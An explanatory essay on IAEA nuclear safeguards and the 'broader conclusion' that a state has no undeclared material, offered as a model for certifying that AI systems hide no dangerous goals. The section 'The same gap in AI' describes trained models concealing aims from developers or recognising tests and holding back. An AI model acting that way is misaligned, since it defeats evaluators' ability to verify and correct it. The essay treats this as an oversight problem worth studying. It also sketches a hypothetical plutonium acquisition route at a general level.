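# The IAEA's "broader conclusion" as a model for certifying that AI systems hide no dangerous goals

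## Why checking declared nuclear material was not enough

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Each year its staff, known as the Secretariat, report their conclusions about the countries under inspection. For some countries they conclude that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which the agency calls the broader conclusion. The word "all" covers both declared material, which the country has reported to the agency, and undeclared material, which it should have reported but did not. The broader conclusion therefore amounts to an official finding that the country has no secret nuclear programme. For 2024 the IAEA drew it for 75 of the 137 countries that had accepted the necessary inspection terms, including Morocco for the first time. The count for 2025 was again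 75, with 63 countries still under evaluation, according to a statement to the agency's board from the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

Official bodies rarely conclude that nothing is being hidden, and it is rarer still for one to renew that conclusion every year. People who worry about advanced artificial intelligence would like a similar conclusion that a given AI system has no dangerous aims which it conceals from its developers. The nuclear case is useful for considering whether an official body could ever say that, and on what evidence, partly because the IAEA did not start out drawing such conclusions. For about twenty years it concentrated on the material that governments had reported, until a country with no recorded violation turned out to have a weapons programme.

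### The treaty and the accounts

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and agrees to let the IAEA verify the promise. The five open only selected facilities to inspection, and the IAEA (2024) limits its yearly conclusion about them to material in those facilities. Members may still run reactors and make their own fuel, which makes verification difficult because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and spent reactor fuel contains plutonium.

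Each non-nuclear-weapon state accepts these checks by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement. "Safeguards" is the agency's word for its inspections and the rules around them. All such agreements follow one model. A committee open to every IAEA member wrote it over 82 meetings between June 1970 and March 1971 (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, 2020). The model obliges the state to place all its nuclear material under safeguards, and gives the agency the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it.

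The main tool is material accounting, which resembles financial bookkeeping with kilograms in place of money. Operators divide a plant into areas and record everything that enters or leaves each one. At intervals they stop and measure what is actually there. The sum for each area is then

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose an area starts an accounting period with 100 kg of uranium, receives 40 kg and ships out 35 kg. Its records should then show 105 kg. If the measured stock is 104.6 kg, 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. The gap is almost never exactly zero, because instruments have errors and material sticks in pipes, so inspectors have to judge whether it is bigger than such causes can explain. They check the operator's figures by weighing items, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. Between visits, they use seals and cameras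 to detect whether anyone has moved anything.

Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. They also have a time limit, based on how long a state would need to turn the stolen material into something usable in a weapon: one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. But some plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel handle so much of it that, as Carlson and colleagues note, accounting could not reveal the loss of one significant quantity over a year.

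### Correct declarations and complete ones

This kind of accounting tests whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material exists in the listed amounts and places. It is a much weaker test of whether the declaration is complete, meaning that no material is missing from the list. Similarly, an accountant could check every line of a shop's stock ledger against the shelves without discovering that the shop keeps unlisted stock in another warehouse.

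The drafters of the model agreement had seen this. Rockwood's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* points out that they considered and rejected a proposal to limit inspection to the material a state had reported. Rockwood, who worked in the agency's legal office from 1985 to 2013, argues that the narrow focus of the early decades was a matter of practice and was never required by law.

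The agency had reasons for checking only declared material. Its planners assumed that a government that wanted a bomb would build secret plants, and they designed inspections to detect material moving between those plants and declared ones. Fuel might disappear from a declared reactor on its way to a hidden plutonium factory, or undeclared uranium might be put into a declared reactor to make plutonium. Either would leave an anomaly that inspectors could find. According to Carlson and colleagues, the agency's officials thought that inspectors, with the methods they then had, would be unable to observe a programme that was secret from end to end. They also thought that no government would tolerate "inspectors roaming around in sovereign States" in search of hidden plants, and they expected countries with their own intelligence services to notice a secret programme and tell the agency.

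The yearly statements of the period kept within these limits. In the statement for 1986, which Carlson and colleagues quote, the Secretariat reported no anomaly that would indicate diversion, its term for the removal of material from peaceful use. It concluded from this that "nuclear material under Agency safeguards" had stayed in peaceful use that year or that the agency could otherwise account for it. The conclusion did not cover material that had never come under safeguards.

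### Iraq, 1991

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Inspectors visited its declared sites and detected no undeclared material or activity. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA rights of access throughout the country that went far beyond the agreement. The inspectors then found undeclared nuclear material, work on several ways to enrich uranium, experiments in extracting plutonium, and development of a weapon design. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the programme as extensive and adds that some of it was close to the open research that the agency was already inspecting.

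The agency missed this because it had no procedure for detecting a programme without obvious links to declared facilities, not because its inspections were careless. It did have the power to carry out special inspections at places a state had not declared, after consulting that state. But Carlson and colleagues observe that the agency had no information specific enough to identify a location. National intelligence services had not provided that information, despite earlier hopes that they would.

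The IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35-country body that oversees the Secretariat, responded within months. In September 1991 the Board and the agency's full membership asked for a check on whether South Africa's inventory, newly under safeguards, was correct and complete. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency must ensure that all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities is under safeguards, and that it may demand special inspections at undeclared places if it has reason to suspect unreported work. That June the Board took up the case of Romania, whose new government had itself reported violations by the regime it replaced.

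### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

North Korea submitted its first declaration in May 1992, listing some separated plutonium among other things, and inspections began. Extracting plutonium from spent fuel leaves behind a liquid waste, and the compositions of the two should be consistent because they come from the same process. The IAEA's analysis showed that they did not match. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* explains that this meant North Korea probably had undeclared plutonium.

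The agency asked for more information and for access to two sites that looked like waste stores. North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency invoked its right to a special inspection, and the Board called the access "essential and urgent". North Korea refused again, and the Board found it in breach of its agreement.

Nothing that inspectors examined at Iraq's declared sites pointed to the secret programme. In North Korea, by contrast, the hidden plutonium had passed through a declared process and left traces, so better laboratory work on declared material showed that the declaration was incomplete, though not what was missing. Seven years later the IAEA (2000) still could not verify that first declaration, and so could not conclude that there had been no diversion in North Korea.

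### Programme 93+2 and the first broader conclusion

In autumn 1991 Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, enlarged his standing group of expert advisers from 14 members to 20 and gave it a year to propose improvements, according to a former inspector's account published by PNNL, a US national laboratory. The group reported in April 1993. Later that year the Secretariat began a reform effort called Programme 93+2 because it was to start in 1993 and finish two years later, in time for the 1995 NPT conference.

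The programme sorted its proposals by legal basis. Some needed no new agreement. The agency could analyse all its information about a country together, instead of judging each facility separately as it had before. It could also require states to show it the designs of new plants early, arrive at declared sites unannounced, and wipe surfaces there for microscopic traces of nuclear material. Other proposals, chiefly fuller reporting by states and visits to places other than declared facilities, went further than existing agreements clearly allowed. In 1995 the Board set the standard for the whole system: the agency must verify that a state's declarations are correct and complete. Governments negotiated a separate instrument, the Model Additional Protocol, for the measures that needed new authority, and the Board approved it in May 1997. Adopting the protocol is voluntary, and a state that does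 so gives the agency more information and access to more places.

After 2012, some governments pressed hard on why the agency had needed a new treaty, the Protocol, if it already had the right to check completeness. They suggested that the right might come only from the Protocol, and that states that declined to sign it owed the agency nothing beyond their declared material. They added that the Board's decisions of 1991 to 1993 concerned particular countries, and that some were only a chairman's summary of a discussion. Rockwood replies that the agreements in question are the same in substance for every country, and that the Board had used chairman's summaries for matters as serious as Iraq's violations. On this reading, the duty already existed under the older agreement, and the Protocol added the tools that had been lacking. Rockwood helped to build the system and is hardly neutral, but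 the proposal that the drafters rejected in 1970 and 1971 is hard to reconcile with the critics' view.

A subtler objection was that the agency could perhaps follow up signs of undeclared work that happened to reach it, but should not go looking for them. Blix had answered this in 1995 with the old story of the person who searches for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there, not because the key is likely to be there.

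The IAEA drew its first broader conclusions for 1999, for two countries that it did not name in its public summary. By the end of that year only eight countries had an Additional Protocol in force, including Japan, Australia, Monaco and the Holy See. The IAEA had finished evaluating everything it knew about the two countries, including the results of inspections under the Protocol. It found no indication that either had diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities. Its evaluation of the other countries with a Protocol in force was still incomplete. The IAEA's *Excerpts from Introductory Statement to Board of Governors* records that the director general, presenting the results in 2000, noted that the yearly statement covered undeclared material "for the first time".

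### The same gap in AI

Developers make an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs score well in training. They can describe the aims they want it to have, but they do not write those aims into it directly, and they cannot read off the aims it ended up with. A hidden goal is an aim that a trained model pursues and does not reveal to its developers or testers. If a model behaves well in every test its developers run, that is good evidence about the situations in the tests, much as a clean set of accounts is good evidence about the material at declared sites. In that sense the declaration is correct, but it may not be complete. The model may also have an aim that none of the tests gave it occasion to act on, or it may recognise a test and hold back. Experiments on recent models have made this second possibility a practical worry. Before 1991 the IAEA counted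 on a secret programme to cause some anomaly at a site that inspectors already visited, and a developer who relies on ordinary tests alone is similarly counting on a hidden goal to show up in those tests.

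## What the Additional Protocol lets inspectors see

Governments wrote the Additional Protocol (standard text INFCIRC/540) so that the IAEA could look for a secret nuclear programme without waiting for it to leave traces at a declared site. A state that adopts it must describe much more of its nuclear industry, including parts that handle no nuclear material, and must let inspectors into many more places, sometimes at two hours' notice. Inspectors are still far from free to go anywhere at any time, because most of their access depends on what the state has declared or on a question about that declaration.

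### The wider declaration

Article 2 lists what the state must report. The first declarations are due within 180 days of the Protocol's entry into force, and most updates by 15 May each year. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explain the purpose of each item and include sample forms for an imaginary country.

The first item on the list is fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, which material accounting cannot detect. Engineers can, for example, develop a centrifuge, the fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, to an advanced stage without putting any uranium in it. The state must describe such research if the government funds, authorises or controls it, even when the work takes place abroad. For purely private research, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to report work on enrichment, on reprocessing (extracting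 plutonium from spent fuel) and on some kinds of radioactive waste. Basic science is exempt. The IAEA suggests asking whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application belongs to the fuel cycle. By this test, a state would report measurements of reaction rates for a reprocessing plant but not similar chemistry for recovering a medical isotope.

The state must also describe every building on each nuclear site and supply a map. The form for Ruritania's research centre gives the size and use of 19 buildings in addition to the nuclear facilities, including a 1,100-square-metre cafeteria. This detail is useful because an existing site already has skilled staff, equipment and services, which makes it a convenient place to hide a small undeclared plant. The state draws the site's boundary, so it could leave out a building it doesn't want to declare.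 The agency recommends that states explain any boundary that looks as if it was adjusted to exclude a building.

The state also reports the location and scale of fifteen manufacturing activities listed in an annex to the Protocol, such as making centrifuge rotors, heavy water or very pure graphite, and building hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material by remote control. Reports on heavy water, for example, could help because it allows a reactor to run on unenriched uranium, and such reactors are a well-known route to plutonium. In Ruritania's first form, one company can make 200 tonnes of heavy water a year and uses about half of that capacity. In the next form, it can make 300 tonnes and uses about 70 per cent, so its output has risen from roughly 100 tonnes a year to 210. Ruritania attributes this to domestic nuclear use and a stock for export. But the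 only power reactor in the sample forms is cooled by ordinary water, so an analyst would want to know where the heavy water was going.

As one check, states report exports of listed equipment and materials every quarter, and an importing state must confirm a delivery within 60 days if the agency asks. If Ruritania sells its heavy water, the sales should appear in its reports and the buyers should be able to confirm them. A supplier's report can also show that a buyer has acquired equipment for which it has declared no use.

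Full accounting under a comprehensive safeguards agreement begins only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so a secret enrichment plant could draw its supply from an earlier stage. Under the Protocol, the state declares its uranium mines and ore-processing plants, working or closed, along with the capacity of each and the country's total output. It also declares stocks of more than ten tonnes of less pure uranium at any one place. Ruritania's list includes a phosphate plant that recovers a tonne of uranium a year as a by-product.

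The last item is the state's general plan for its fuel cycle over the next ten years. A government can leave out whatever it likes, so the plan proves little by itself. But the agency can compare it with what the state later buys and builds. If a state declares no interest in reprocessing and then builds a reprocessing laboratory, the agency will expect an explanation.

A state with a secret programme will lie in these forms. A longer declaration should be harder to falsify, because every entry has to agree with the others, with other countries' export reports, with satellite images and with what inspectors find on site.

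### Where inspectors may go

The Protocol calls its visits complementary access. Inspectors must give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2021). The notice is in writing and states the reasons. What they may do depends on the kind of place and the grounds for going there:

| Place | Grounds for a visit | What inspectors may do |
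|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | To assure the absence of undeclared material and activities | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
| Declared mines, ore plants, raw-material stores and waste locations | The same | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, count and sample nuclear material, examine records |
| A plant that the state declares decommissioned | To confirm that it is | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
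| Declared research and manufacturing locations away from nuclear sites | A question or inconsistency about the declaration | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine production and shipping records |
| Any other place the agency names | A question or inconsistency about the declaration | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation only if the samples do not settle the matter |

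Inspectors need no suspicion to visit the places in the first two rows. The agency must choose these visits selectively and may not work through the declarations mechanically, but it can pick a building because nobody has looked there for a while. Any finding of absence, whether about a country or an AI model, needs a power like this, because inspectors who may look only where they already suspect something will never examine a well-hidden programme. To visit the places in the last two rows, inspectors must have a specific question, and usually they must put it to the state first. If the state cannot provide access to one of these places, it must try to satisfy the agency by other means. For a place the agency has named, those means can include access to a neighbouring place. The Protocol gives inspectors no right to interview staff.

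A state can ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors see during a visit. Article 7 allows this to keep weapons-relevant know-how from spreading, to meet safety and security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The host might cover a machine, switch off a screen or agree a route through the building. Military secrecy is not a separate ground. A non-nuclear-weapon state cannot put a base off limits simply because it is military, but it can ask for managed access there. The United States, which as a nuclear-weapon state accepted the Protocol by choice, kept a right to exclude activities of direct national security significance. The IAEA asks states to identify in advance, in their declarations, places where they may want managed access, and it judges each proposal against the purpose of the visit. Any arrangement must still let inspectors obtain "credible assurance" that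 the location contains nothing undeclared, though the two sides may disagree about how much inspectors need to see for that.

### What a swipe can show

Environmental sampling eases this conflict, because a cloth wiped along a ledge reveals little about the machine next to it. Plants that process uranium or plutonium shed dust. When uranium hexafluoride, the gas inside enrichment centrifuges, leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms tiny solid particles that settle on pipes, floors and clothing. Inspectors wipe these surfaces with clean cotton cloths, seal the cloths in bags and send them to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria and to partner laboratories elsewhere. Analysts there find individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. They often use a beam of ions to knock atoms off a particle, then sort the atoms by mass.

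A single particle is enough to reveal enrichment because it contains so many atoms. A sphere of uranium dioxide one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about 6 × 10⁻¹² grams and contains roughly 13 billion uranium atoms. In natural uranium, about 90 million of them, or 0.72 per cent, are uranium-235. That share can be 4 per cent in power-station fuel and 90 per cent in uranium suited to weapons. No natural process produces either of these higher shares, so a particle with one of them must have come from enriched material. If analysts measured the whole cloth at once, the natural uranium in ordinary dust could hide the particle's enrichment.

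Reprocessing also leaves traces. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a particle that isn't fallout from old bomb tests points to a reactor. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, and weapons producers prefer short stays. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the ratio of the two indicates when someone last purified the plutonium.

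Inspectors cannot tell from a particle how much material there was, or whether anyone processed it in that building. The particle may have arrived on second-hand equipment, which is how Iran explained enriched particles that inspectors found in the country. A workshop that builds centrifuges but has never fed uranium into them will have no such particles.

### Following one question

An example in the Ruritania forms helps show how these powers fit together. The research centre's site once included three buildings where scientists studied low-grade uranium ore. Ruritania has since sold them to private companies and redrawn the site boundary to exclude them. One now houses a physics company, whose owners are willing to meet the agency but call their work highly proprietary.

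Suppose another country's quarterly report then shows a delivery of enrichment equipment to the physics company, and nothing in Ruritania's declarations accounts for it. The agency first asks Ruritania to clarify, as it must before requesting access unless delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. It may not draw a conclusion until Ruritania has had a chance to answer. Ruritania replies that the equipment is for an experiment on metals, but offers no documents.

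The building now lies outside the site's boundary, so the agency can no longer simply choose to visit it. It has to name the building as a location connected with an inconsistency. The agency gives 24 hours' notice, Ruritania asks for managed access, and the company covers its apparatus. The inspectors wipe door frames, ventilation grilles and the floor.

If the laboratory finds only natural uranium, the old ore studies could explain it, so the samples settle little. The inspectors may then return to look around and use radiation detectors. If the laboratory finds uranium enriched to 20 per cent, the ore studies cannot explain it. The agency must report the result to Ruritania within 30 days of establishing it, and asks for an explanation. Ruritania says that the particles came in on a used pump. The agency can ask where the pump came from and try to get samples from its previous owner, but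 needs that owner's government to cooperate.

At this point the Protocol gives inspectors few further powers. They cannot force entry or seize the company's files, and they can search its other premises only if a question leads them there. If Ruritania stops cooperating, the Secretariat can report to the Board of Governors, which can demand access, find the state in breach of its agreement and refer it to the UN Security Council. North Korea refused access in 1993 even after the Board had demanded it.

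### Gaps in the Protocol itself

The Protocol's text sets some of the limits. Article 9 bars inspectors from asking for wide-area sampling until the Board has approved the method and its procedures. In this kind of sampling, inspectors would collect air, water or soil across a region to find a plant whose location they do not know. The sampling in the Ruritania example requires a named place, so it does little to help an agency that does not know where to look.

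The lists of equipment are also old. According to *IAEA Safeguards* (2019), by Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, the export list comes from a 1995 version of the control list used by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. The group's list was in its thirteenth version by 2016. The Board could update the Protocol's lists for all parties at once, and the changes would take effect after four months, but by 2019 it had never convened the expert group that would advise it. In 2006 the Secretariat proposed adding, among other things, the storage of sensitive equipment, since it had no routine way to learn where a state kept parts taken from dismantled plants. The committee considering the proposal reached no agreement. Iran led the resistance, and other governments were wary after the misuse of intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

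A harder dispute is about weapons work that involves no nuclear material, such as shaping the explosive charges that compress a bomb's core. Article 2 does not require states to declare this work, so a state can object that a request to visit a workshop where it is done is unrelated to its declaration. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, said in 2005 that the agency's legal authority over such work was limited without some "nexus" to nuclear material. Governments that want a narrower mandate for the agency still cite the remark.

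Rockwood and colleagues think it is a misreading to require a link to nuclear material before the agency can seek access. The older comprehensive safeguards agreement lets the agency seek access whenever its information is inadequate for its task, and mentions no such link. They say officials first spoke of a nexus for tactical reasons, because a divided Board would more readily back a request clearly connected to nuclear material. They add that signs of weapons work are a reason to doubt that a state has declared all its nuclear material. Their reading of the agreement seems right, but it means the agency would have to rely for this access on special inspections, which it almost never uses, rather than on the Protocol's routine visits.

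States do not always meet the obligations they accept. In the five years or so before 2019, more than 30 per cent of states with a Protocol had problems with their reports, and some had not sent even the first one. A few refused environmental sampling or denied inspectors access. Rockwood and colleagues caution that an official who refuses may just as easily be unaware of the rules as have something to hide.

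### States that have not signed

The Protocol's largest limit is that states can decline it. At the end of June 2025, 144 states had one in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Of these, 138 had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the other six were the five nuclear-weapon states and India. Another 47 states had a safeguards agreement but no Protocol. A draft text from an NPT conference, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, calls joining a "sovereign decision" but says the Protocol is a legal obligation once in force. Brazil, which has an enrichment industry and no Protocol, opposes making it the standard for all states.

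In these 47 states, the agency keeps its older powers, including taking swipe samples at places its inspectors may already enter, but routine inspections reach only agreed points within declared facilities. Short notice does not make up for this limit. A proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would allow visits with as little as two hours' warning, but only at declared sites, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* points out.

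To go further without a Protocol, the agency needs a special inspection. On paper, this is stronger than complementary access. It can reach undeclared places, inspectors need not begin with samples, and the question need not concern an Article 2 declaration. But the state may refuse at first, and the agency must then persuade the Board that access is urgent. A request therefore comes close to a public accusation. Before 1991 the agency had formally invoked the power three times, always for declared places. Romania's new government itself requested the special inspection there in 1992. As of 2019, the agency had formally invoked the power to enter undeclared places only in North Korea, and that attempt failed. Rockwood and colleagues write that the power has atrophied because the agency is reluctant to invoke it, although this is somewhat less worrying in states with a Protocol, where complementary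 access is available.

The comprehensive agreement and the Protocol together may not give inspectors enough authority when a government is determined to obstruct them. Inspectors exposed Iraq's programme after 1991 using access granted by the Security Council. A former head of the agency's safeguards department argued, in a study for the Belfer Center and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that inspectors sometimes need more authority than the two instruments provide in order to give adequate assurance in time.

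## How the agency evaluates a state

The IAEA interprets the information from inspections and declarations through state evaluation, a continuing check of whether everything the agency knows about a country is consistent. *The Process of Drawing Safeguards Conclusions* (Stevens, 2011), a set of IAEA training slides, lists three questions for evaluators: whether all the information is consistent, whether the picture of the country's present and planned nuclear programme is complete, and whether there is enough information to draw a conclusion.

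Evaluators need to consider how much information they have, as well as whether it is consistent, because a country that has reported almost nothing will rarely contradict itself.

### Where the information comes from

Most of the information comes from governments. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives yearly totals of around 700,000 entries in accounting reports and 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols. Staff check each item against its counterparts. If one plant reports shipping 40 kg of uranium, another plant should report receiving it, even if the two are in different countries. Analysts can also use records unrelated to safeguards. For example, radiotherapy machines can contain depleted uranium shielding, so analysts can compare a country's declared stock with the agency's directory of radiotherapy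 centres.

The agency adds the results of its own work, such as measurements, swipe samples and camera footage. The IAEA says its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024. When a swipe result does not match the activity declared there, analysts check for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination, and raise the matter with the government if necessary.

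Everything else comes from open sources and third parties. Analysts read scientific papers, patents, trade data and company websites, and in 2014 the agency bought satellite images from about 20 commercial suppliers. Other governments may also volunteer information, including export orders they have refused and intelligence they have collected. The agency says that some of this third-party information has proved accurate, some has not been credible, and all of it makes up a very small part of the total. But one tip about a building can matter more than thousands of routine accounting entries.

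### From possible routes to a yearly plan

The Secretariat has an evaluation group for each country with a safeguards agreement. A country officer leads the group, which includes specialists in the country's type of nuclear industry. The group begins with acquisition path analysis, listing the technically plausible ways the country could obtain weapon-usable material. The analysis does not cover whether the government wants a weapon or how it would turn the material into one.

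The group then breaks each route into steps. For each step it sets a technical objective, which is something to detect, such as the removal of spent fuel from a particular reactor. It chooses measures that could meet each objective and schedules them in an annual plan.

In 2024 the Secretariat finished a stricter version of the procedure, which the IAEA described in 2025. Evaluators now estimate how long each route would take. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped define a model secret plant with standard processing times, so that different groups make the same assumptions. A route of up to two years counts as near term, one of two to five years as medium term, and anything longer as long term. Short routes, and those that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the processes that make them, get higher detection goals and more frequent checks. The group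 sets a performance target for each step so that the steps together meet the goal for the route.

An imaginary country has a uranium mine, a fairly large research reactor with hot cells next to it, and no enrichment plant. One route to a bomb's worth of plutonium is to place extra pieces of uranium, called targets, in the reactor. If the reactor could make 2 kg of plutonium a year this way, the 8 kg in a significant quantity would take four years. After a short irradiation, a kilogram of uranium contains very roughly a gram of plutonium, so the country would need about eight tonnes of uranium, or two tonnes a year. If the workshops already exist and the last batch takes six months to process, the whole route takes four and a half years and counts as medium term.

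| Step | Trace it could leave | Measure that would look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Take two tonnes of uranium a year from the mine | More digging, or more processing chemicals, than the declared output requires | Comparison of declared capacity and output, satellite images, complementary access |
| Purify the uranium and make targets in a secret workshop | Purchases of acid, furnaces and metal casing; uranium dust | Other countries' export reports, refused orders, swipes if the agency can name the building |
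| Irradiate the targets in the declared reactor | Unexplained movements near the core; running hours that do not fit the declared research | Cameras, inspections, operating records, checks of the reactor against its declared design |
| Extract the plutonium in the hot cells | Plutonium particles, solvent purchases, radioactive liquid waste | Swipes, inspections, checks for new equipment |
| Turn the plutonium into metal in a secret laboratory | Purchases of sealed glove boxes; plutonium dust | Trade data, scientific literature, complementary access if there is a lead |

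Some of these steps are easier to detect than others. Full accounting begins only after the mining stage, and if the mine produces 50 tonnes a year, two missing tonnes could pass as a slightly poorer grade of ore. The laboratory for the last step could be hidden in an ordinary building. The reactor is a better place to look because the targets must pass through a declared site where inspectors already have cameras. An evaluation group would probably focus on the reactor and hot cells and accept weaker coverage of the mine.

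The government could avoid that surveillance by building a secret reactor. Analysts have to treat this as a separate route and look for its construction work, cooling system and purchases. The agency relies on complementary access and analysis at headquarters to look for steps at undeclared places. It also reassesses at set intervals how capable the country is of developing enrichment, reactors and reprocessing. The method depends on a complete list of routes, because the agency can set objectives only for routes it has identified. Physics limits the list, because nearly all plausible routes end in highly enriched uranium or plutonium and only a few known processes produce either.

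### From an anomaly to a finding

Evaluators follow up on inconsistencies. A satellite image might show a building that is missing from the declared site map, or a published paper might describe an experiment with uranium that is not listed in any inventory. The agency asks the government for an explanation or a correction, and it can send inspectors if the answer is inadequate. Many of these inconsistencies are clerical errors. The evaluators record their work, findings and recommended conclusion in a state evaluation report.

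Colleagues in the same division then check the report, and their director clears it. A committee for the whole safeguards department and a separate quality section also examine it. The committee makes a recommendation to the director general, who reports the findings for all countries to the Board of Governors in a yearly Safeguards Implementation Report with restricted circulation. The Board discusses this report, takes note of it and authorises publication of a short statement. It does not vote on each country's conclusion or see the full file behind it.

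To draw the broader conclusion, the Secretariat must have completed enough verification work, dealt with every anomaly it identified, and found nothing that "in its judgement" would be a safeguards concern. The planning rules have become quite detailed, but this last condition still gives the Secretariat discretion to decide when a government's explanation is good enough.

### Why the first conclusion takes years

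There is no fixed waiting period between an Additional Protocol taking effect and the broader conclusion. The state's first declaration can take six months. The agency then has to compare it with decades of older reports, visit places it may never have seen, and settle any questions that arise, some of which will concern people who have retired and equipment that no longer exists. Late or incomplete declarations add to the delay.

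Australia's Protocol entered into force in December 1997, and by 2001 the country had moved to integrated safeguards, the adjusted inspection plan that only countries with the broader conclusion can receive. Its first conclusion therefore took about three years at most. South Korea's Protocol entered into force in February 2004, and its first conclusion was for 2007. Morocco's entered into force in April 2011, but the agency did not draw the conclusion until its statement for 2024, thirteen years later. How many questions a country has to answer, and how quickly it can answer them, probably matter more than the size of its nuclear industry. Size cannot explain these differences, since South Korea has a large fleet of power reactors and Morocco has a single research reactor.

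Waiting for the broader conclusion does not by itself mean that the agency suspects a country. For 2024, the agency was still evaluating whether 61 countries with a Protocol had undeclared material, and it concluded that their declared material had remained in peaceful use.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea received the broader conclusion fairly quickly, even though its first declaration under the Protocol revealed secret uranium enrichment. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes the case in unusual detail, and the plutonium part of the case closely resembles the hypothetical route above.

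In November 1997 the agency found two particles of slightly irradiated depleted uranium, with plutonium, in swipe samples from hot cells beside a research reactor in Seoul. No declared activity explained them. Because sampling in hot cells was fairly new, the agency treated the result cautiously and waited until December 1999 to open consultations with South Korea, which acknowledged nothing. Further samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and in March 2004 the government admitted to a plutonium experiment.

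South Korean scientists had irradiated a small fuel assembly containing 2.5 kg of depleted uranium for 82 days in 1981, then dissolved it in the spring of 1982 and separated some of the plutonium. An official inventory dated 31 May 1982 still listed the assembly as being in the reactor. In 1983, South Korea reported it to the agency as discarded and never irradiated. The assembly had contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity.

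The enrichment work came to light through South Korea's own declaration. In December 2002 and April 2003 the agency asked to visit a laser research centre at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), and South Korea refused both times. After the Protocol took effect, inspectors entered the centre in March 2004, but the government would not let them take swipe samples until it had submitted its declaration. It still said that the laser programme used no nuclear material. On 23 August it submitted the declaration, disclosing that scientists at the centre had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had made only 200 milligrams, with an average enrichment of about 10 per cent, but some of it had reached 77 per cent.

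The government said it had learned of the work only that June. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* suggests that KAERI thought it could conceal the experiments because the amounts of material were so small. The Arms Control Association notes that South Korea had run a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s and ended it under American pressure. That history made it harder to treat the experiments as mere curiosity, although the agency found no evidence of a production programme.

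Through further questions, inspectors learned that South Korea had made about 154 kg of natural uranium metal in the 1980s without reporting it, and that the laser experiments had used some of this metal. The agency also asked about an experiment it had read about in open sources, and South Korea disclosed that it had attempted chemical enrichment between 1979 and 1981. All three kinds of information had contributed, since swipes exposed the plutonium work, the government's declaration revealed the laser experiments, and published material led the agency to the chemical experiment.

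By November 2004 the agency still had much to resolve. The operating records of the plutonium experiment were missing. Inspectors could not confirm how much metal the uranium laboratories had made, because South Korea had dismantled them in 1994. The losses reported from that work looked high. The agency also wanted to know more about the foreign help behind the laser programme. South Korea said the uranium in one sample came from a former coal mine, but the laboratory found that it was depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment and cannot be mined.

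The Board's response was mild. In a statement published by the IAEA (2004), the Board's chair called the failure to report the work a "serious concern". The chair added that the quantities were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was cooperating actively. The Board did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer it to the Security Council.

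Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) contrasts the agency's treatment of South Korea with its treatment of Iran, on which it reported the same week. The article points out that both countries had secretly converted and enriched uranium and separated plutonium, and that Iran's comparable laser experiments had used 8 kg of natural uranium metal to South Korea's 3.5 kg. The comparison is fair for the type of violation, but Iran was also building an industrial enrichment plant, which made its unanswered questions more urgent. Outsiders could not tell how much of the Board's leniency toward South Korea was due to the small quantities, the country's cooperation, or its alliances.

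When the agency drew the broader conclusion for South Korea for 2007, it was satisfied that it understood the country's past work well enough and had found no sign of remaining undeclared material or activities. It was not declaring that South Korea had always kept its promises. The case is encouraging about the sensitivity of swipe samples but less so about speed, since more than six years passed between the first particles and the admission.

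### The argument over tailored inspections

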